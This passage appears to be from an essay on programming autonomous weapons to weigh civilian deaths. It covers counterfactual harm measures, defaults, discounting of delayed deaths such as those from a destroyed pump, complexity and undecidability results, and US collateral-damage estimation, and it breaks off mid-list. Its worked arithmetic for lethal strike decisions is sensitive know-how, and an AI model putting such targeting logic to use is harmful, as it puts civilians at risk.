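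The designer also has to choose whose deaths count. Arkin's governor counted soldiers as well as civilians, whereas under proportionality only harm to civilians counts against a strike. If the person killed in the convoy case is a civilian and the three saved are soldiers on the aircraft's side, the strike prevents more harm than it causes only if each soldier counts for more than a third of a civilian. Some military ethicists hold that soldiers may raise the risk to enemy civilians to lower their own. Simpson and Müller reject that view in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), although they defend some autonomous weapons.

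Views differ on which soldiers it is permissible to kill. On the traditional legal view, combatants on both sides are legitimate targets. Revisionist philosophers argue that soldiers who fight for a just cause have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. To follow the revisionist view, a weapon would need information about whose cause is just, which sensors can't detect.

Finally, the designer has to decide whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Let $k$ be the number of unprevented deaths that count as much as one caused death. Striking the convoy then scores $k$ and waiting scores 3, so the aircraft fires when $k < 3$. Setting $k = 1$ gives the instruction to preserve life. Winfield's robot did this in effect, since it scored danger to the person in the same way whether the danger came from the hole or from the robot's own bumper. As $k$ grows without limit,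 the objective turns into a constraint against killing. (If remote effects count too, such a constraint may forbid almost everything, since nearly any act contributes to some death eventually.)

Delayed deaths make it harder to say what the machine caused. Suppose again that the strike has a 30% chance of breaking the pump, which adds 1.2 expected deaths from disease. The aircraft could be said to cause those deaths, or only to fail to prevent deaths that a repair crew could also have prevented. With $k = 1.5$, the strike scores $1.5 \times 2.2 = 3.3$ if the aircraft caused them and $1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7$ if it did not. Waiting scores 3, so the aircraft holds fire in the first case and shoots in the second.

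### Harm as a comparison

The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm relies on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. On this account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. They compare the action taken, $a$, with a default action, $\bar a$, which may be doing nothing. When the possible outcomes form a list, the harm is

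$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $x$ is the circumstances, $y$ is what happened and $U$ is how well off the person is. $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome under the default, and $y^*$ runs through its possible values. To compute the harm, a program infers from what happened what must have been true of this person, works out how she would have fared under the default, and records any loss. If she is better off than she would have been, the "max" makes the harm zero, so a gain in one possible case cannot cancel a loss in another. The expected harm of an action is the average of $h$ over its possible outcomes.

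Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, who are resistant to it. Half of those recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Their model assumes that resistance, allergy and the ability to recover untreated are independent. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

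| Per 100 patients | Survivors | Deaths among people who would have recovered untreated | Survivors who would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 10 | 40 |

An objective of preserving life ranks the two treatments equally, although doctors, according to Richens and colleagues, systematically prefer treatment 1.

The figure of 10 depends on the traits being independent. If the allergy occurred only in people who would have died anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If it occurred only in people who would have recovered, treatment 2 would harm 20 in every 100. The survival rates would be the same in every case, so counting survivors cannot show how many people were harmed, however many patients there are. A program also needs a causal model of who would have lived. For the victims of an air strike, nobody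 can run even the trial that gives the survival rates.

To combine harm with other goals, Richens and colleagues subtract it from the person's welfare, using a weight $\lambda$ that they call harm aversion:

$$V = U - \lambda h.$$

If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5. Above $\lambda = 3$, the program ranks no treatment above treatment 2, even though 50 in 100 patients then die instead of 20. In the convoy case, $\lambda$ is equivalent to the weight $k$, with $k = 1 + \lambda$, but only if the program computes harm person by person. If $U is instead the total number of survivors, the "max" gives zero because the strike leaves more people alive than waiting does, and the death of the person the bomb killed isn't counted as harm.

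A modest amount of harm aversion can sacrifice little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

Richens and colleagues prove that a designer cannot, in general, avoid the counterfactual by giving deaths after treatment 2 a worse score. For any score that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, under mild conditions, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the highest-scoring policy does needless harm, even if the program retrains. Harm is needless when another action would do at least as well for the person on average with less expected harm. The proof does not show how common such changes are, but a weapon tuned in one war and used in another could well encounter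 one.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

The counterfactual account has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause of death acts before another can. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. Two camps lie close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone bombs the refugees' camp by mistake. It surely harms the refugees, but a comparison with holding fire gives a harm of zero, because the rebels would have killed the same people.

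Beckers and colleagues answer with a different test of causation. Let $B$ mean that the drone bombs the refugees, $A$ that the rebels set out to attack, $R$ that the rebels kill the refugees, and $D$ that the refugees die. The rebels can only kill people who are still alive, so

$$R = A \text{ and not } B, \qquad D = B \text{ or } R.$$

Without the bomb, $R$ would become true and the refugees would still die. But the test lets us hold other facts as they actually were. The rebels killed nobody, so we can keep $R$ false. With $R$ false and no bomb, the refugees would live, so the bombing caused their deaths.

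Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by adding a second measure, direct harm, which excludes effects that run through paths the modeller chooses, such as other people's actions. If the rebels' behaviour is held fixed, the drone's direct harm is the entire death toll. They keep the original measure, total harm, because they think some cases call for it. They compare a pickpocket who takes $1 from Bob, and so stops another thief from taking $2, with a woman who shoots Bob because she has no other way to save him from being tortured to death. Intuitively, only the pickpocket harms Bob, even though the two cases have the same causal structure. Beckers and colleagues object that letting modellers choose which paths to count gives them too much freedom to choose the verdict.

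Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which the causal test finds harm where there seems to be none. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and another will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The first sharpshooter did not fire, and the causal test allows that fact to be held fixed when we imagine the officer swimming out. The soldier lives in that imagined case, so the officer counts as having harmed him, even though the officer could not have saved him.

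Neither measure is safe to build into a weapon by itself. If the weapon measures total harm, one wrong prediction about the rebels can make it record a massacre as harmless. Measuring direct harm avoids that error, but it could leave out the deaths from the broken pump, because they depend on whether a repair crew comes.

### The choice of default

The amount of harm also depends on the default. Suppose a patient with the disease from the earlier example goes untreated and dies. If the person who left him untreated was a passer-by with no duty to help, Richens and colleagues take "no treatment" as the default, and the harm is zero. If it was a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1, the default is treatment 1. In their model, the doctor's neglect has an expected harm of 0.3, because 30 in every 100 patients would die untreated but survive with treatment 1.

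For a weapon, the default might be holding fire or whatever human soldiers would have done. Suppose soldiers would have stopped the convoy by shelling the road, killing the same civilian and one more. The aircraft's strike harmed one person compared with holding fire, but compared with the shelling it harmed nobody and saved a life. A supporter and a critic of the weapon could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether it did harm.

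Beckers and colleagues see a flaw in measuring harm against any default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, terrible reaction, the measured harm is zero when following the guidelines is the default, because the action and the default are the same. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline for comparison and implies no approval. If the baseline is no treatment, the harm appears. This answer is fair, but someone must still pick a baseline for each question, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for doing so.

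Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of welfare, $d$. In their definition, an action harms a person when both of these conditions hold:

- the person ends up worse off than $d$;
- the action, rather than some available alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

*Quantifying Harm*, expanded in 2026, applies this definition to the two treatments, taking $d$ to be the welfare of a cured patient. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after it and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of those. The paper's objection to using "no treatment" as the default is that treating nobody would then harm nobody. Its own method avoids this. By the same arithmetic, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46%, because half would die and one treatment or the other would have saved 92% of them.

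Richens and colleagues think 16% is the wrong answer for treatment 1, because doctors usually describe a drug's harms by comparing it with a placebo rather than with the best possible drug for each patient.

The choice of the default $d$ can also settle the question of doing versus allowing without anyone noticing. For Billy and the five patients, Beckers and colleagues set $d$ at each person's current state of health and conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms no one. But the five patients then die, which is surely worse than their current state, so the conclusion holds only if $d$ for them is the expected course of their illness. If $d$ is staying alive, as it is for Billy, refusing to operate harms all five. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will choose different defaults, and consider this flexibility a strength. Whoever sets $d$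 for a weapon therefore decides how much its inaction counts as harm.

The list of available actions also matters. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its makers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If its only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved and escaped unhurt. If he is right, adding "alert the driver" to the list makes the harm strict. Similarly, a weapon that can only fire or hold fire may look blameless because nobody gave it a way to warn people first.

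Checking every alternative, and every set of facts that might stay fixed, quickly takes too much computation. Beckers and colleagues expect the models used in practice to be small enough for this. Richens and colleagues doubt it, and note that the method does not fit even their own drug example, where the dose can take any value. A weapon with seconds to choose a release position would have the same problem.

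### Adding up harms or protecting each person

Even with a perfect measure of harm to one person, we would still need a way to combine harms to many people. The simplest method is to add them up. Arkin does this in his case for autonomous weapons, which holds that using them is justified if fewer people die than in war between humans. Beckers and colleagues doubt that a sum is enough, because a policy that harms 1,000 people out of 100,000 seems worse if all 1,000 come from one poor minority than if they are picked at random. They suggest that people list groups beforehand and add a penalty whenever the average harm to one of those groups exceeds the overall average by a set amount.

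A rights-based view starts from what each person can object to. It was designed for human agents, whose duties correspond to other people's rights. A civilian's right not to be shot, for example, corresponds to a soldier's duty not to shoot her. An autonomous weapon has no duties in this sense, because it cannot understand that anyone has rights, so it is unclear how it could violate a right. But someone built and launched the weapon, so it would be odd to call its victims merely unlucky, like people struck by lightning.

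Programmers could make an autonomous weapon act as if it had duties, but some moral distinctions depend on intentions. Many people think it less bad to bomb a weapons factory while foreseeing civilian deaths than to kill the same civilians to spread terror. If an autonomous weapon destroys the factory and kills the civilians with one bomb, it may have no intention that settles which kind of act this was. A rule that mentions only the victims, such as "never kill civilians", avoids this problem.

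Simpson and Müller assign the duties to people. Public authorities set a "tolerance level", which is how reliably a weapon must attack only legitimate targets. Engineers must build weapons that meet that level, and commanders must use them only in the conditions for which it was set. The moral question is then how much risk these people may impose on civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller answer it by comparing policies for a population of 20 million, the first two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman.

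| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Someone who only adds up deaths prefers F to E. Simpson and Müller think F is wrong because it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of everyone else. G is also unequal, but it lowers everyone's risk, so nobody can complain of being put in more danger for the benefit of others. H would be fairer than G if it were available.

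Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G. The side that uses them keeps its own soldiers out of danger, and civilians on the other side also become safer if the machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Let $r_1$ be those civilians' risk of unjust death when all the attacking forces are human, and $r_2$ their risk when the forces include autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller require that $r_2 < r_1$ and that $r_2$ be as low as technology allows. A weapon that attacked one civilian for every 100 combatants could meet both conditions. They say these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they leave open the serious objection that such weapons might make governments readier to go to war. In that case, civilians could fairly compare their risk with what it would be in peacetime instead of in a war between humans.

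Simpson and Müller's test sets no time limit on the deaths it counts, so it is stricter than it looks. Suppose autonomous weapons cut the risk of dying in an attack from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 in each of two equally large towns, but also destroy a pumping station that soldiers would have spared. Over the next year, disease adds a 3 in 10,000 risk of death in the town that relied on the station. The average risk across the two towns still falls from 4 to 3.5 in 10,000, so the weapons are better on the aggregating view. But the risk in the town without clean water rises from 4 to 5 in 10,000, and Simpson and Müller object to policy F on the same grounds.

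## How far ahead can and should the machine look?

If autonomous weapons destroy a town's pumping station, the resulting deaths from disease count against the weapons only if someone tracks them for a year. Stopping earlier, or giving later deaths less weight, treats some victims as less important than others, so deciding how far ahead to look is partly a moral choice. Computation also limits how far ahead the machine can look, because a longer period can turn an easy calculation into one that no computer could finish.

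### Three ways to add up the future

Programs that plan over time usually divide it into steps and add up a reward or a cost for each step. Let $d_t$ be the expected number of deaths in step $t$, with the decision at $t = 0$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to programs that learn from rewards, distinguishes tasks with a finite horizon from tasks that continue indefinitely, where the program either discounts later rewards or takes their long-run average. For deaths, the three totals are

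$$\text{finite: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} d_t, \qquad \text{discounted: } \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t d_t, \qquad \text{average: } \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} d_t.$$

A finite horizon gives full weight to the first $H$ steps and none to the rest. If each step is a month, $H = 12$ leaves out all four deaths from the broken pump in the convoy case, and $H = 13$ includes them all. A discounted sum reduces the weight of a death gradually, multiplying it by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, at each further step.

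The average gives every month equal weight, but any one-off loss disappears from it, since 4 deaths divided by an ever larger $n$ approaches zero. It is useful only for comparing policies that a machine repeats. Suppose a convoy came every month and every strike broke another pump. Always striking would lead to 1 death a month for the first year and 5 a month after that, while always waiting would lead to 3 a month, so waiting has the lower long-run average.

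How far ahead does a discounted sum look? Call the total weight of all steps $S$. Multiplying $S$ by $\gamma$ gives the same series without its first term, so

$$S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots, \qquad S - \gamma S = 1, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

If one person died in every step forever, the discounted total would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same as counting that many steps in full and ignoring the rest. This number of steps is usually called the "effective horizon". With $\gamma = 0.99$ a month, it is 100 months.

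The name is a little misleading, because a lot of weight lies beyond that point. The steps from $H$ onward have a total weight of $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. If at most $M$ people can die in any step, a program that stops at step $H$ therefore ignores at most

$$\frac{M\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

discounted deaths. As a share of the total weight, this is $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, stopping after 100 months ignores 37% of the weight. To bring the share below some small $\varepsilon$, the program has to continue for $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma$ steps, which is how *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ that is 459 months. Even then, if 1,000 people could die in a single month, the ignored part could amount to about 1,000 discounted deaths.

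The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each step lasts 0.1 seconds and $\gamma = 0.95$, so the effective horizon is 2 seconds. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 extends the horizon to only 10 seconds, and a death one minute later then counts for about a four-hundredth as much as a death now. A designer who copied that value of $\gamma$ from a robot-control program into a weapon would probably not notice that they had made a moral decision.

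### The discount factor in the convoy case

The strike kills 1 person at once and, if the pump certainly breaks, 4 more after twelve months. Waiting costs 3 lives at once. With a monthly discount factor $\gamma$, the strike looks better when

$$1 + 4\gamma^{12} < 3, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma^{12} < \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad \gamma < \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/12} \approx 0.944.$$

At $\gamma = 0.944$ the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is about 18 months. That is longer than the delay before the deaths, yet the aircraft is on the point of firing, so a horizon that extends past the later deaths doesn't guarantee that they will change the decision. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines the effective horizon differently, as the time by which half the total weight has passed. This is $\ln(1/2)/\ln\gamma$, or 12 months here.

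A factor of 0.944 a month halves the weight of a death every year, so one death today counts as much as about 1,000 deaths in ten years' time. Few people would defend that openly. A discount of 3% a year reduces the weight of the four later deaths only to 3.88, and the aircraft holds its fire. Over a century, though, even 3% a year makes one death today count as much as 21 later deaths.

If the pump breaks only with probability $p$, the strike looks better when $p\gamma^{12} < 1/2$. At $p = 0.9$, the threshold for $\gamma$ rises to about 0.952. When $p$ is below one half, the aircraft fires regardless of $\gamma$. Because $p$ and $\gamma^{12}$ are multiplied together, a designer who includes her doubts about the pump in $p$ and then also lowers $\gamma$ because the future is uncertain counts the same doubts twice.

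### Should later deaths count for less?

Several philosophers have argued that a life should not count for less merely because it is lived later. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), held that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from an impartial point of view. Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher who wrote on how much a nation should save, argued in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is ethically indefensible and comes from a weak imagination.

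In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that resembles the pump, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. Parfit thought the delay no more excused this person than distance would excuse someone who shot an arrow into a faraway wood and hit a stranger. He also pointed out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

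Sidgwick made an exception for uncertainty. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that discounting suits a process that has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, such as a robot that might break down. Then $\gamma^t$ is the chance that the process is still running at step $t$, and the discounted sum is the expected total reward, with later rewards valued as much as earlier ones.

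For a weapon, though, what matters is how long the damage lasts, not when the machine breaks down. People will still drink from the river even if someone shoots down the aircraft the day after the strike. Suppose engineers have a 5.6% chance each month of repairing the pump. The chance that it is still broken after a year is $0.944^{12}$, or about one half, and the strike then causes 2 expected deaths from disease. A monthly discount factor of 0.944 could therefore be exactly right for this pump, but it would be badly wrong for an unexploded bomb, which might stay dangerous for decades. A single discount factor is right only if all harms fade at the same rate, so it is safer to put the chance of repair into $p$ and leave the deaths at full weight.

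*Decision-Theoretic Planning* also gives the economists' reason for discounting, which is that people can invest a reward they receive early. That reason applies to the money for a new pump, but not to what happens to the people who drink from it.

Many designers choose $\gamma$ for a third reason, mathematical convenience. A factor below 1 keeps an infinite sum finite and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, gives strong guarantees that standard planning methods will converge on an answer. These are good engineering reasons, but they have no bearing on how much a later death should count. When the length of a task is known, *Reinforcement Learning* allows $\gamma = 1$, which gives every death before the end date the same weight but requires the designer to justify that date.

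### Combining objectives with different discount factors

A machine may also have to serve people who discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that the machine cannot combine their objectives consistently unless its rewards depend on what has already happened. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) gives a simple example of such a reward, in which a diner values dessert only after the main course.

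Pitis begins with a procrastinator who each day either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

| Plan | Value as judged today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

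The procrastinator's best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow he faces the same options with the same values, so he plays again. He ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

The numbers could also apply to a military robot that either patrols a road or repairs water pipes each day. Its commander cares mostly about today's patrol, and a relief agency cares almost as much about later repairs as about today's. Each morning the robot would plan to start repairs the next day, so it would never repair anything.

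The proof assumes conditions that sound harmless. Each objective, and their combination, must follow the standard rules for choosing under uncertainty. The machine's preferences today about tomorrow's actions must match the preferences it will have tomorrow. If two plans are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination. The method must work for any set of objectives, and each objective must make some difference.

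By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights $w_i$ (plus a constant). Pitis calculates the weight on objective $i$ from the next step onward in two ways. Discounting each objective first and then combining them gives $w_i\gamma_i$. Combining them first and then discounting the total by a shared factor $\gamma_\Sigma$ gives $w_i\gamma_\Sigma$. For two objectives,

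$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma_\Sigma \quad\text{and}\quad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma_\Sigma.$$

Neither weight is zero, so $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma_\Sigma$. If the objectives have different discount factors, the conditions contradict each other.

The machine can avoid endless procrastination by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after each step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, and another day of play followed by work is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.68$, so the machine starts working. It has to remember only one extra number per objective. Winfield's rescue robot dithered because it lacked a similar memory.

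But as Pitis recognises, this repair makes the machine follow the first day's preferences forever. After ten days, the weight on play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3% of its original size. A robot that had patrolled and repaired under this scheme would hardly respond to a new threat on the road, because its designers fixed the balance on the day they switched it on. Pitis therefore suggests letting old preferences fade gradually. In one version of the example, the agent comes to value occasional play over the first ten days. Keeping 90% of the accumulated weight at each step still achieves 3.105 of the first day's maximum of 3.200, while allowing later preferences to influence what the agent does.

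The contradiction also disappears if all the objectives share one discount factor. Anyone who agrees with Sidgwick can therefore avoid it for objectives that count lives by setting every factor to 1 over a finite period and representing uncertainty with probabilities. This option is less attractive over an infinite future, because two plans may both lead to infinitely many deaths. Pitis also cites proofs that no rule can both treat all generations equally and always prefer a change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

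### What a computer can work out

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how much computation a machine would need to follow various moral theories. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If the time doubles with each added item, a faster computer helps very little.

Stenseke first imagines an oracle that instantly foresees the result of any action, in order to separate choosing from predicting. If the machine can choose only one of $n$ possible actions, it queries the oracle $n$ times and picks the action with the best result. Choosing a plan that combines actions is harder, because the value of two actions together may differ from the sum of their separate values. For example, bombing either of two bridges might leave a town with a supply route, while bombing both would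 cut it off. If a plan can contain any number of the actions, the machine has to check $2^n - 1$ combinations, and the number grows even faster if their order matters.

| Possible actions | Plans if order is irrelevant | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | More than 6 quintillion |

Order does matter in war, since warning people before a strike is not the same as warning them afterwards.

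No such oracle exists, so a real machine has to infer causes and effects. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events make others more or less likely. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley, with eight events, including rain, a public holiday and stressed operators. Both exact and approximate inference in such networks are NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for either would also solve a huge family of problems that nobody has found a fast way to solve.

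The speed of inference depends heavily on the shape of the network. Inference is fast when events form a single chain, as when a strike breaks a pump, people drink from the river and some of them fall ill. A city's power, water, hospitals and roads all depend on one another, and inference could be very hard in a network that represents them accurately. An engineer can simplify the network, but Stenseke warns that the simplified version is not guaranteed to describe reality.

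Lengthening the horizon adds its own difficulty. Planners often work backward from the last step. Let $v_n(s)$ be the fewest expected deaths achievable from situation $s$ with $n$ steps left, $d(s,a)$ the deaths that action $a$ causes now, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that it leads to situation $s'$. Starting from $v_0 = 0$, the program computes

$$v_n(s) = \min_a \Big\{ d(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{n-1}(s') \Big\}.$$

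This procedure, value iteration, needs one round for each step. Looking a year ahead takes 12 rounds with monthly steps and about 63 million with half-second steps. The number 63 million has only 26 binary digits, but each extra digit doubles the work. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved that when the horizon is written in binary, any method for finding the best first action takes exponential time in the worst case.

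All this assumes that the machine can fully observe its situation. If it can observe only part of it, its best action may depend on its whole history of observations. With one yes-or-no reading a month, there are 4,096 possible histories after a year and more than $10^{36}$ after ten years.

| What the machine observes | Horizon | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Up to roughly the number of possible situations | Tractable |
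| Everything | Any finite length, written in binary | Exponential time in the worst case |
| Everything | Infinite | Tractable |
| Part of the world | Up to roughly the number of possible situations | PSPACE-complete, which most experts believe to be intractable |
| Part of the world | Infinite | Undecidable: no program can solve every case |

Planning over an infinite horizon can be easier than planning over a very long finite one. If the machine observes everything and the task never ends, the time remaining never changes, so the best action depends only on the present situation. With a deadline, the best action can also depend on how many steps are left. Even tractable cases require listing every possible situation, and 40 yes-or-no facts about a city give about a trillion.

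Accepting a nearly perfect plan does not always make planning easier. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) showed that when the machine observes only part of the world, no fast program can guarantee a plan within a fixed percentage of the best, unless widely held beliefs about computing are false. Discounting helps with infinite horizons because it limits how much everything after step $H$ can matter. The machine can then stop planning at step $H$ with a known maximum error, even if planning that far takes too long in practice. This gives engineers a reason to discount, but it does not answer Parfit's moral objection to discounting.

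Planning inspections to see whether the damage is getting worse is also hard. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. An army with more damaged water stations than inspection drones would have much the same problem. Finding the best way to divide attention, or even a good approximation, is again intractable in general.

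Following rules seems to take much less computation. Stenseke cites Lindner and colleagues, who found that a program can check a plan against a list of duties in time proportional to its length, while checking whether the plan is permissible on utilitarian grounds is PSPACE-complete. But the machine must still recognise the situations where a rule applies, and someone must have made sure that obeying the rule is right in all of them.

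Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that consequentialism (the view that outcomes determine what is right) may work better as an ideal than as a method for making decisions. The first conclusion is less damaging than it sounds, because the results concern the hardest cases of each problem, and Lusena and colleagues say that existing programs are both fast and nearly optimal on many other cases. A supporter of autonomous weapons could also reply that human soldiers don't find optimal plans either.

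### A choice that no program can always get right

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that a machine could fail even with complete information and unlimited time. They adapt the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people to another. In their early versions, the agent fails for ordinary reasons. For example, it shoots a villain who was about to change her mind, or one whose switch was too rusty to move.

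In the last version, the villain says she has reformed. She has written software to control the railway switch and hands over the complete code. The code determines whether a robot must release her, because the software is safe, or detain her, because some input would make the software send a train toward workers on a closed track.

The proof depends on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program called Checker could. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Checker to determine whether that program stops when run on its own text. Contrary loops forever if Checker outputs yes, and stops if it outputs no. When Contrary runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what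 Checker predicts. This contradicts the assumption that Checker is always correct, so Checker cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues then turn every halting question into a question about switch software. Take any program $B$ and input $y$, and build the software as follows:

1. Read an incoming signal $z$ and let $n$ be its length.
2. Run $B$ on $y$ for $n$ steps.
3. If $B$ has stopped by then, carry out the instruction that sends the train toward the workers. Otherwise, finish without doing so.

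If $B$ stops on $y$ after $N$ steps, every signal of length $N$ or more triggers the deadly instruction, and if $B$ never stops, no signal does. The software is therefore dangerous exactly when $B$ stops on $y$, so a robot that could always judge the software correctly could solve the halting problem. Knowing that the software contains no infinite loop doesn't help the robot, because the software itself always finishes in time proportional to the length of the signal.

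The robot could test longer and longer signals, and it will eventually find out if the software is dangerous. But if the software is safe, the robot will go on testing forever, because the next signal might always be deadly, and an innocent engineer will stay in custody.

In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the software of some self-driving cars travelling in convoys, and an army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and inspect their code. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious. By the same proof, no program for the drone can always choose correctly.

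Englert and colleagues prove that every program makes a mistake, or never answers, in at least some cases. Some program still gives the right answer for any single piece of software, if only by always printing "release" or always printing "detain". They say that the cases where a program fails might be rare and artificial, but that it is hard even to say how rare, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion depends on how one encodes them. They also make no claim about whether a human guard would do better, so the proof alone gives no reason to prefer soldiers to machines.

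Englert and colleagues suggest that a robot's own moral behaviour may be hard to verify for the same reason. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' more sweeping version of this argument. Fox finds that a standard theorem about undecidable properties of programs does not automatically cover traits such as being moral, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait is not necessarily impossible.

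### What follows for real weapons

Real weapons have limited memory and receive signals of limited length, so strict undecidability does not apply to them. A robot could in principle test every possible signal, but there are more than $10^{90}$ signals of up to 300 bits, which is too many to test in practice.

Designers can often avoid this undecidability by not asking the machine to judge arbitrary software. Englert and colleagues, who would prefer that nobody develop autonomous weapons, recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking a finished proof is routine, even though no program can decide every case. The method will reject some safe software that lacks a proof, which is acceptable for a weapon. They also worry that armies will cite the theorem as an excuse and call an unlawful killing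 a provably unavoidable error. That excuse would be weak if the army could have demanded a proof and did not.

A proof of this kind covers only what the specification mentions, so a fully verified aircraft could still destroy the pump.

Computing limits matter most for a weapon that plans long sequences of actions in a city it can only partly observe. They hardly matter for the single strike on the convoy, where there are two options and the sum $1 + 4p$ takes almost no time to calculate. In that case the aircraft lacks reliable values for $p$ and for the number of people who will fall ill if the pump breaks, and a faster computer would not supply them.

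## How are deaths that come long after an attack estimated?

Armed forces often estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but they mostly count the people the explosion will hit. Researchers estimate later deaths from disease, hunger and lost medical care, but usually after the event and for a whole war. The aircraft in the convoy case would need an estimate of how many later deaths one particular strike will add, and neither kind provides one.

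### What US forces compute before a strike

The public version of the US method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A later version is classified, according to Defense Daily. The 2015 version has the analyst work through five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
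3. Could another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Is that excessive for the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

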